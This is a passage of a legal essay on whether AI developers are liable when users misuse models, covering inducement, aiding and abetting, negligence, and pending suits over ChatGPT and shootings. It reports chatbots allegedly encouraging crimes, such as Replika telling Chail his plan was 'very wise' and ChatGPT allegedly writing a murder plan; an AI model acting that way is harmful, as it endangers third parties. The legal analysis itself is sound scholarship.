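| Sample prompts and galleries | A prompt, chosen by the developer, for a fake email from a bank | An automatic feed that happens to include a user's fake email |
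| Fine-tuning | Training a model to defraud people, then selling it for that purpose | Training a model on attacks in order to test safeguards |
| "Uncensored" branding | Promotion on a forum for fraudsters | Promotion to novelists who are tired of refusals |
| Internal messages | A plan to recruit customers whom a rival banned for fraud | A warning that criminals may misuse the model |
| Pricing | A share of the money that users extort | A fee that rises with use |

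An advertisement is weak evidence that a seller encouraged misuse if customers can follow it lawfully. Sony urged Betamax buyers to "build a library" of recordings, and Souter did not treat this as encouraging infringement because building a library did not necessarily infringe copyright. Similarly, advertising a model that can break into networks is stronger evidence of encouraging misuse on a market for stolen passwords than at a conference for security professionals, who may have lawful uses for it.

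Calling a model "uncensored" proves little about the developer's intent unless the developer also promotes criminal uses. Seeking out Napster's users was incriminating because 87% of the files available on Napster were copyrighted. The people who want a model with fewer refusals are a much more varied group, including doctors and security researchers with legitimate questions that other models refuse to answer, and a developer can serve them without wanting to help criminals.

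If a model fine-tuned for a forbidden task still has substantial lawful uses, the victim would need more than the fine-tuning to prove inducement, such as instructions to the staff who prepared the training examples. If the developer never releases the fine-tuned model, there is no inducement, because nobody has received it. Pricing is usually weaker evidence than fine-tuning. Midjourney charges from $10 to $120 a month, with more generation at the higher prices, but many lawful businesses also charge more for heavier use.

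A harder question is whether the model's answers count as encouragement. Souter counted it against Grokster and StreamCast that they had helped users who emailed them about copyrighted files, and a model that writes attack code on request also helps its user. But people at those companies had answered the emails, even if Grokster's founder said he often did not read them fully. When a model answers, no one at the developer decides to help that user. If every harmful answer counted as encouragement, a developer would be liable for misuse it had tried to prevent, and intent would no longer matter. The answers should count only if other evidence shows that the developer wanted the model to help with crimes.

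### Applying the rule to the hospital attack

The developer in case C is the most clearly liable, because it advertises to people who want to break into systems. The patient might not have to prove that the attacker saw an advertisement. Souter explained in another footnote that when a company intends and encourages unlawful use, distributing the product is itself part of the wrong.

*Grokster* is a copyright decision, so it does not settle a personal injury claim. But in *Kalem*, the *Ben-Hur* case, the Court had already said that liability for encouraging a wrong rests "on principles recognized in every part of the law". This gives the patient a good argument that such liability should extend to her injury. If the developer encouraged the misuse by publishing instructions, it might raise a free speech defence, as publishers of crime manuals have done.

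The developers in case A, where the attacker hid his purpose, and case D, where the weights are open, did nothing to encourage the attack. The developer in case B is probably not liable on this ground either, because a flag from its monitoring shows at most that it knew about the attacker's plans.

One recent ruling might help the patient in case B. Six days after *Cox*, a California court let a photographer's claims against Twitter proceed where he alleged that it had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The court distinguished *Cox* because the defendant in that case had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit reads the decision as a sign that ignoring specific warnings may still create liability. Relying on the ruling would be risky for the patient because that view is hard to reconcile with footnote 12 or *Cox* itself, and because the court was deciding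 only whether the photographer had alleged enough to proceed.

### Silence, research and honest developers

The rule depends heavily on words and marketing, so a developer can often avoid liability by saying nothing. If StreamCast had never mentioned Napster, the film and music companies would have had a much weaker case, although its users might have copied just as many songs. Criminals can discover what a popular model can do without any advertising aimed at them. The rule will also do little about the worst harms, because a developer whose model helps someone make a biological weapon is very unlikely to have promoted it for that.

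Liability for encouraging misuse makes it harder for businesses to sell specifically to criminals. These businesses have to reach their customers, and any advertisement or sample prompt they use to do so could become evidence.

More worryingly, the rule could discourage safety research. Suppose a developer tests its model before release and finds that it can help novices attack hospitals. Under *Grokster*, a report of this finding would show that the developer knew of a risk, which is not enough for liability. But a victim's lawyer could combine the report with evidence of weak filters and growing revenue to argue that the developer wanted the criminals' business. Without any sign that the developer encouraged misuse, this argument should fail, but the developer might first have to pay for a long case.

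Avoiding the research would also carry some legal risk. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that Ochoa discusses, the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding confirmation of a likely infringement can count as knowledge of it. StreamCast's efforts to block monitoring of its network also made its intentions look worse. A developer that investigates a danger and records what it did in response has better evidence of good faith than one that refuses to investigate.

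The main argument for requiring intent is that it leaves honest developers free to release capable models. In *Grokster*, Justice Breyer joined the Court's decision on inducement but defended *Sony*'s protection for sellers who do not encourage infringement. He worried that small inventors would face expensive trials if courts asked for detailed proof of a product's likely uses. He also doubted that judges could settle technical disputes on which experts disagreed, such as whether Grokster could have filtered its network. Under an intent rule, a court would not have to decide whether a better filter could have stopped the hospital attack without also blocking the hospital's own security staff.

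But Breyer also relied on copyright owners having other ways to protect themselves. The record industry had filed thousands of lawsuits against people who shared files, and cheap legal downloads were drawing customers away from piracy. The patient has no comparable alternatives if her attacker is anonymous or abroad. If intent were the only basis for a claim against the developer, she would often recover nothing, even if the developer could easily have prevented the attack.

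## Liability for knowingly helping a wrongdoer

If a developer never promoted hacking, the injured hospital patient's best remaining way to hold it responsible for the attacker's wrong is to sue it for aiding and abetting. Unlike inducement, aiding and abetting does not require the developer to have encouraged the attack.

Many states base their rule on section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. The law firm Vondran Legal explains that a victim must generally prove that someone else committed a tort, that the defendant knew of the wrongful conduct, and that the defendant substantially assisted or encouraged it. The patient can easily prove the first point, and the model's help was clearly substantial if the attacker could not have managed alone, but she will have difficulty proving that the developer knew about the attack.

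The leading recent decisions are U.S. Supreme Court rulings on federal statutes. The Court relied on common-law principles to interpret those statutes, so state judges will probably take the rulings seriously in injury cases. But each state can still define aiding and abetting for itself.

### Why Twitter was not liable for a terrorist attack

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an ISIS attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of victims sued several social-media companies under a statute that lets Americans injured by international terrorism recover damages from those who aid and abet it. They alleged that ISIS supporters used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this but failed to remove those users.

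The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. As the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains, courts must consider knowledge and assistance "in tandem", so weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. For example, a man who drives a robber to the bank helps so much that he may be liable even if he has only a rough idea of the plan, while a shopkeeper who sells the robber gloves would have to know much more.

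In *Taamneh*, the evidence was weak on both points. The relatives could not connect the companies' services closely enough to the nightclub attack. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* stresses that a defendant must have helped with the particular wrong, not just with a criminal "enterprise" in general. The companies also treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users, a relationship the Court called "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent".

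The Court called the companies "passive", even though their algorithms choose what each user sees, because ISIS had used only standard features that were open to everyone. It added that a company might be liable on weaker evidence of knowledge if it deliberately promoted a particular terrorist group's content. The law firm Akerman notes that Justice Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was narrow.

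### Gun makers, dealers and the duty to intervene

Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Court applied the same principles to companies that sell goods. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico relied on an exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers.

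Mexico mainly alleged that the manufacturers knowingly supplied rogue dealers who sold to traffickers. It also complained that they imposed too few controls on their distributors, designed and marketed some guns in ways that appealed to cartels, and had not developed serial numbers that criminals could not remove.

In June 2025 the Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Kagan, whose opinion is quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not named the rogue dealers or identified any specific illegal sale that a manufacturer had assisted. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers, and by Mexico's own account they treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. A claim about so many unspecified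 crimes would have needed evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

Kagan distinguished between taking part in a crime and failing to prevent it. A company's failure to act will rarely make it an accomplice unless the law separately requires the company to act. The manufacturers could perhaps have identified the rogue dealers and cut them off, but not doing so was only a failure to stop other people's crimes.

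She contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, a 1943 criminal case. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

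The distinction between acting and failing to act is less clear when a company keeps supplying a customer it knows to be a criminal. Each new sale is an act, but a court can also describe it as a failure to cut the customer off. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that knowingly selling to rogue dealers, without more, could ever count as aiding and abetting. Her doubt is a serious obstacle for the patient in case B, where the developer kept serving the attacker after its monitoring flagged the attacker's aim.

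### When knowledge is strong enough to show intent

Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion in *Cox*, which Justice Jackson joined, gives the patient a better argument. Like the U.S. Supreme Court majority, Sotomayor required intent. But she explained that under the common law, a court can infer intent if the defendant acts knowing that harm is certain or substantially certain to follow. If someone hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it, the law can treat the giver as having intended the shooting, even if the giver did not want it.

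Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, because it could not tell who was using a connection to infringe. Even in a family home, the infringer might have been a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections belonged to smaller internet providers with thousands of customers.

That gap in knowledge is much smaller for the developer of a hosted model if the user has named the hospital and asked for working attack code.

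The majority was reluctant to expand liability that Congress had not expressly created. That concern matters little in a state injury case, because judges made the rule on aiding and abetting. Sotomayor's account is therefore a better guide to the patient's claim than the majority's.

### The photographer's 111 pictures

In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, the California case about a photographer's ignored notices, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong gave specific warnings much more weight. She held that the photographer had adequately alleged that Twitter actually knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it, because Twitter could have taken the simple step of removing the 111 pictures in his takedown requests. She rejected his inducement theory because failing to remove a picture does not show an aim of promoting infringement. She also held that he had sued too late over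 38 of the pictures.

The details of the notices seem to have mattered. A year earlier, another judge in the same district had found the same photographer's claims against TikTok inadequate, partly because he had not said when he sent his notices or how they identified the infringing material.

In *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, Goldman (2026) argues that the Twitter ruling is wrong on almost every point. He suspects that Frimpong had written most of it before the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, since she applied the old test of knowledge and material contribution and dealt with *Cox* only in a footnote. There she distinguished the case because Twitter had taken no action. Goldman replies that Cox had taken no action either. That goes too far, because Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but he is right that the old test did not survive *Cox*. The Twitter ruling is therefore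 weak authority in copyright. Its reasoning fits ordinary aiding and abetting better, because a host that receives a precise warning about one picture knows more than Cox did, and can easily remove the picture without disconnecting a household.

### When the model writes the help

Twitter carried messages that ISIS supporters had written, and the gun makers sold finished guns. A general-purpose model produces something new for each request. If the attacker describes the hospital's software and asks for code to break into it, the model may write code specific to that software.

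The developer can still argue that the same model answers every user under the same rules, and that nobody at the company chose to help the wrongdoer. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) conclude in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that *Taamneh* probably rules out liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases". In their view, a developer is probably not liable just because it knows in general that its model gives advice that helps criminals. They think it might be liable if its staff trained the model to satisfy every request, including criminal ones, but they expect such cases to be rare.

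The patient can answer that writing attack code is more than standing by. She could compare the developer with Backpage, a classified ads website whose managers were convicted of promoting prostitution. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for AI, contrasts that case with the failed prosecution of the delivery company FedEx. Backpage's staff edited ads to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. The government dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that it could prove intent.

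A model tailors its help closely, as Backpage did, but treats its customers evenly, like FedEx. Equal treatment is good evidence that a company was not trying to attract criminals, but it is a much weaker defence once the company knows what a particular customer is planning. For example, a chemist who sells poison to a man who has just said he will kill his wife cannot excuse the sale on the ground that all customers pay the same price.

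The model's authorship therefore strengthens the patient's evidence that the developer assisted the attack, and makes it hard for the developer to claim it was passive. It does not show that the developer knew about the attack, unless a court treats the developer as knowing what the user typed into the model.

### Whose knowledge counts

A company normally knows things through its employees, but no employee reads most conversations with a chatbot. *Unsettled Law* (2024) points out that developers do not know exactly what a model will produce in response to a prompt, and may therefore escape virtually all criminal liability. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a "responsibility gap" that arises because software has no legal personality and cannot have a guilty mind.

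Krook uses the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill the Queen, to illustrate the problem. When Chail described his plan to a companion chatbot made by Replika, it replied, "That's very wise." Krook argues that a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English law requires only slight encouragement. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for Chail's crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability.

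A court could close the gap by treating everything a model processes as known to its developer. Just Security raises the related possibility that courts will one day apply to AI agents a rule like the one for corporate employees. Since 1909, American corporations have been criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and partly for the company's benefit.

Treating whatever users tell a general-purpose model as known to its developer would go too far. The developer would be treated as knowing of a planned crime whenever a user typed one in, and would have helped whenever the model gave a useful answer. It could then be liable for almost any attack by a user who disclosed their plans, however good its safeguards were. It would also be treated as knowing of crimes when no human reader would claim to know, because people also describe crimes when they are writing novels,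 testing safeguards or joking.

Counting only what employees have read has the opposite fault, because a company could avoid knowledge by keeping its staff away from the evidence. A better rule would distinguish a user's conversation with the model from a warning about that user sent to staff. If a developer builds a system to find dangerous users and report them to its safety team, an unread report is like an unopened letter delivered to the company's office. The report's arrival does not prove that anyone knew what it said, but a court can reasonably ask why nobody read it.

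### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is testing an accomplice theory in criminal law. In April 2026 he opened an investigation into OpenAI because the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Under Florida law, someone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if the chatbot were a person, it would be charged with first-degree murder as a principal, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

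That comparison skips the hardest part of the case, which is proving knowledge and intent. Prosecutors could examine what a human adviser knew and wanted, but ChatGPT is not a person, so they will probably need evidence about the people at OpenAI. Uthmeier's subpoenas suggest that he understands this. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists demands for OpenAI's policies and training materials on user threats, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and the names and roles of the employees who work on ChatGPT. The purpose is partly to learn "what people knew", according to *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting* (Caputo, 2026). OpenAI has denied any responsibility for the shooting (Fortune, 2026).

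The investigation was still open in September 2026, when Uthmeier said his office was examining what executives knew and intended (FOX 13 News, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). He also called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (WLRN, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026), which may mean he doubts that existing law is enough.

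Federal prosecutors have signalled more caution. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but Just Security expects the department to take a similar view of AI.

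### Two of the hospital cases

The patient's claim fails in case A, however much the model contributed to the attack, because the developer did not know about the attack. The attacker hid his purpose, and nothing alerted the developer to it. The developer's general awareness that some users are criminals does not help her, because the social-media companies and the gun makers had the same awareness and were not held liable.

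The patient's claim in case B depends on what the flag contained, who read it and when. Suppose an employee read a conversation in which the user named the hospital and said he meant to shut down its records system. The employee left the account open, and the model then wrote the attack code. A court that followed Sotomayor's reasoning could infer that the developer intended to help. The patient can identify the attacker's account, the target and the answers that helped, which Mexico could not do for a single gun sale. She should win on these facts, but a court might disagree because Kagan doubted whether a company is liable for merely continuing to supply known wrongdoers.

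A vaguer flag is much weaker evidence. If only one in twenty flagged users is planning an attack, an employee who sees only the flag knows of a 5% risk, far below substantial certainty. A flag that arrives after the model has written the code is no evidence of what the developer knew while its model was helping. If nobody opened the flag, the patient probably cannot prove knowledge unless the developer deliberately avoided reading it.

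### The penalty for looking

This rule can punish a developer for monitoring its users. Suppose two developers host equally capable models, and the same man uses both to prepare attacks. The first developer looks for misuse, and an employee reads a clear warning but fails to act, so the developer may be liable for aiding and abetting. The second never looks for misuse and can truthfully say that it knew nothing, even though it did no more to prevent the attacks.

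A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to monitor less, keep records for a shorter time or let software handle flags. A developer that keeps monitoring might close every flagged account to be safe, which would shut out many security researchers and novelists along with a few criminals. Just Security more sensibly advises developers to monitor actively and respond promptly to credible warnings. That works for a company with enough staff to deal with what it finds, but it is less reassuring for one that receives thousands of flags a day and will inevitably misjudge some.

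The rule against deliberately avoiding knowledge, called the willful blindness doctrine, removes part of this incentive. The Supreme Court applied it in *Global-Tech*, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that it could help prove a developer's state of mind if the developer knew of specific incidents connected to a crime. In case B, a manager who saw an alarming summary and told staff not to open the conversation would gain nothing by doing so.

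But the doctrine requires suspicion of something specific. A backlog of unread flags may show only that the safety team was too small. A developer that never installed monitoring is even less likely to be liable under the doctrine, because it had no reason to suspect this attacker and so had nothing specific to avoid learning. Failing to monitor may have been careless, but aiding and abetting requires more than carelessness. To recover from that developer, the patient would have to sue in negligence and argue that it owed her a duty to monitor.

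## Negligence when a user commits the harm

In a negligence suit, the injured patient has to prove that a careful developer would have acted differently, and that she would then have escaped injury. She does not have to prove that the developer wanted the attack or knew about it. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Several victims of chatbot users, or their families, are now suing for negligence.

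### When a company must protect strangers

American law generally does not require people to stop one person from hurting another. A burglary victim, for example, cannot sue someone who overheard the burglar's plans and did nothing. Courts make exceptions if the defendant's own conduct created or increased the danger, or if the defendant had a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim, as a jailer has with a prisoner or a hotel with a guest.

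The patient will rely mainly on the developer's own conduct. Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend owes a duty to other road users, because the loan adds to the danger. A developer whose model writes attack code for a hacker also adds to the danger. But courts do not impose a duty on every seller whose customers might cause harm. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the successor to the summary that many states follow on aiding and abetting. Its drafters accept that some buyers will foreseeably misuse cars or guns, but want judges to consider public policy before letting a jury decide whether a shop should have screened its customers. Judges have ruled, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a valid driving licence.

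If a judge likens a general-purpose model to a car, the patient could lose before a jury hears about the developer's safeguards. The comparison fits a hosted model poorly, because the developer supplies new help with every answer, while a car dealer supplies nothing after the sale.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, uses a two-step test for duty, set out in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). A court first asks whether the defendant created the risk or had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. If so, the court can still refuse to recognise a duty for policy reasons, such as the burden on defendants and the consequences for the community. A developer would probably focus on these policy reasons, because a duty to every possible victim of every user could be enormous.

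### The therapist's duty to warn

The best-known special relationship of this kind comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

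The California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim or telling the police. The defendants objected that patients would stop confiding in therapists, but the court replied that confidentiality must give way when the public is in danger.

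California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a boy who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened any identifiable child. In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some states never adopted the duty, including Texas, whose highest court rejected it in 1999.

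Like a therapist, a chatbot's developer may receive a confession that nobody else hears. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge whether a threat is real. A developer may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence for harmless reasons. A broad duty to report users would lead developers to send the police many false alarms and expose innocent people's private conversations.

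The patient can avoid most of this problem by showing that the developer should have stopped helping the attacker, not that it should have warned someone. Refusing his next request would not have revealed his conversations to anyone. A court could therefore reject the comparison with therapists and still hold that the developer had to take care over what its own model supplied.

### How courts judge reasonable care

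If the developer owes the patient a duty, she must then prove that the developer was careless. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < PL.

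Suppose a developer is deciding whether to have staff review accounts that its software has flagged for hacking. The reviews would cost $1 million a year, and delays would cost honest security researchers another $500,000, so the burden of the precaution, B, is $1.5 million. The reviews would cut the annual chance that a user carries out an attack causing $40 million of harm from 10% to 4%. They would therefore prevent an expected loss of 6% of $40 million, or $2.4 million a year. This is more than B, so a developer that skips the reviews is careless. But if the reviews were so clumsy that honest users lost $2 million a year, B would rise to $3 million, and skipping them would be reasonable.

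In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and judges usually ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is still useful because it includes the burden that safeguards place on people they wrongly block. A developer can defend a permissive model by showing that a stricter one would have refused too many legitimate requests from nurses, programmers or security staff.

Negligence also covers a failure to look for misuse. A developer that never monitors its users may be careless if monitoring was affordable and would probably have revealed the attack. Developers therefore have to meet the same standard whether or not they look for misuse.

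Jurors can also compare the developer with its competitors. Hand explained the limits of this comparison in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not yet provide radios, but Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A developer therefore cannot rely entirely on its rivals' lack of a safeguard, though it will struggle to explain lacking one that they all have.

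Only a few companies build the most capable models, so two or three of them could change what counts as normal practice. Ramakrishnan notes that law professors Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma have suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. Courts usually judge a doctor's care by the medical profession's customs. Doing the same for AI would give developers much control over the standard that juries apply to them.

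### Published safety frameworks as evidence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which gives juries something more specific to examine. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Ramakrishnan notes that California's legislators included a finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

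Neither law lets an injured third party sue over a violation, but a developer's framework can still help her prove negligence. If the developer promised to review certain warnings within a day and left one unreviewed for a month, she can argue that it failed to take a precaution it had itself considered reasonable. American courts generally let juries consider a company's internal safety rules but don't treat every breach of them as negligence. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself, but only if the legislature meant the statute to protect that kind of victim from that kind of harm.

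This last condition would probably defeat the patient's claim. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its provision on cyberattacks covers those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but a human directed the attack on the hospital. The developer's framework may not address attacks as small as this one. The framework would be much more useful to the victims of a biological weapon.

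Following its own framework does not prove that a developer was careful, since the developer wrote it. Lawyers may also advise developers to promise as little as the statutes allow, because every precise promise could later become evidence against them. Courts can discourage this by comparing frameworks and requiring a developer with an unusually vague one to explain why its competitors could be more specific.

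### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

The patient must also connect the developer's carelessness to her injury. In the past, courts often held that a deliberate crime broke that connection. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), petrol leaked from a derailed tank car and a man set it alight with a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had dropped the match carelessly, but not if he had started the fire on purpose.

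That court abandoned any such general rule in 1991, in a case about a suspected arson. Courts now commonly ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If a developer was careless because it left out a filter meant to stop hackers, it can hardly avoid liability by arguing that a hacker's crime was too surprising.

Factual causation will usually be harder for the victim to prove. She has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the user could easily have found the same information in a library or on a website, the model may have made no difference. But public information can still be hard to use. A novice may have every manual he needs and still not know why his code keeps failing, and a model that finds the mistake has given him important help.

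*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this difference in a laboratory experiment with 153 novices, randomly divided into two groups. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted practical tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from genetic material. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

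The group with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

Even if the true figure were 1.4, it would not be enough for a victim with no other evidence. Of every 14 people who succeeded with AI, ten would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that AI made the difference for any one of them would be 4 in 14, or about 29%. A victim has to show more than 50%, which would require AI to more than double the success rate. Courts have used the same arithmetic in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. But the average effect on novices matters little if there is strong evidence about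 the particular user, such as conversations showing that he failed repeatedly until the model corrected him.

The trial cannot settle the question for later models, which are far more capable. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and in June 2026 that one of them could do so. The trial also measured manual laboratory work, which a model can explain but not do, whereas it can write and test attack code itself. The results are therefore weak evidence about the hospital attack, even for models released in 2025.

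### The pending suits

No ruling reported by early December 2026 decides whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger whom a user attacks. The facts below are allegations unless a company or an authority has confirmed them.

Two of the earliest suits concern a man who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT drove him to it, and his mother's estate is suing separately in a California state court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the son's estate to proceed with its federal suit without waiting for the state case, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his explanation that what OpenAI knew about the risk of self-harm may differ from what it knew about the risk of harm to others. That distinction could weaken the mother's estate's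 case, because evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users does not necessarily show that it should have expected a murder.

#### Florida State University

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the murders, has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports her allegation that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave him information about timing, location, guns and ammunition. Joshi argues that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when a user might be planning an imminent attack.

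OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged a crime. In August a survivor separately sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The motion appears to be undecided.

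The plaintiffs have a reasonable argument on duty under Florida law. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a defendant owes a duty when its conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk". In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's negligence claim over her son's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, although the person harmed in that case was the user, and it later settled. Breach and causation look harder to prove. Thousands of students might innocently ask when a building is busy, so much depends on whether Ikner's other messages made his purpose clear.

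#### The attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and carelessly released a product that has helped mass shooters. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as public safety). *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September without deciding whether the claims were sound.

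Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot had encouraged delusions and had assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide (Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users. California's attorney general also sued in November, alleging public nuisance and deceptive safety claims (Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

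A state that sues over misleading advertising does not have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular shooting victim or that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so it may win without helping the patient much. But any internal documents released through these suits could help private plaintiffs show what OpenAI knew and which precautions it rejected.

Another private suit, from November 2026, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him and avoid being caught, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the conversations show this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the model merely repeated public facts. Ramakrishnan's proposal for plain malfunctions might also help the suit reach a jury.

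#### Tumbler Ridge

The suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, contain the strongest evidence of advance warning. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home and six people at her former school, then killed herself. At least 27 other people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

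OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff discussed telling the police but decided against it. She later opened a second account. After the shooting, Altman wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" about the banned account, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports.

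Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The province alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). It wants compensation for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care. Much of that loss is financial, so the province may have more trouble establishing a duty of care than the people who were shot would.

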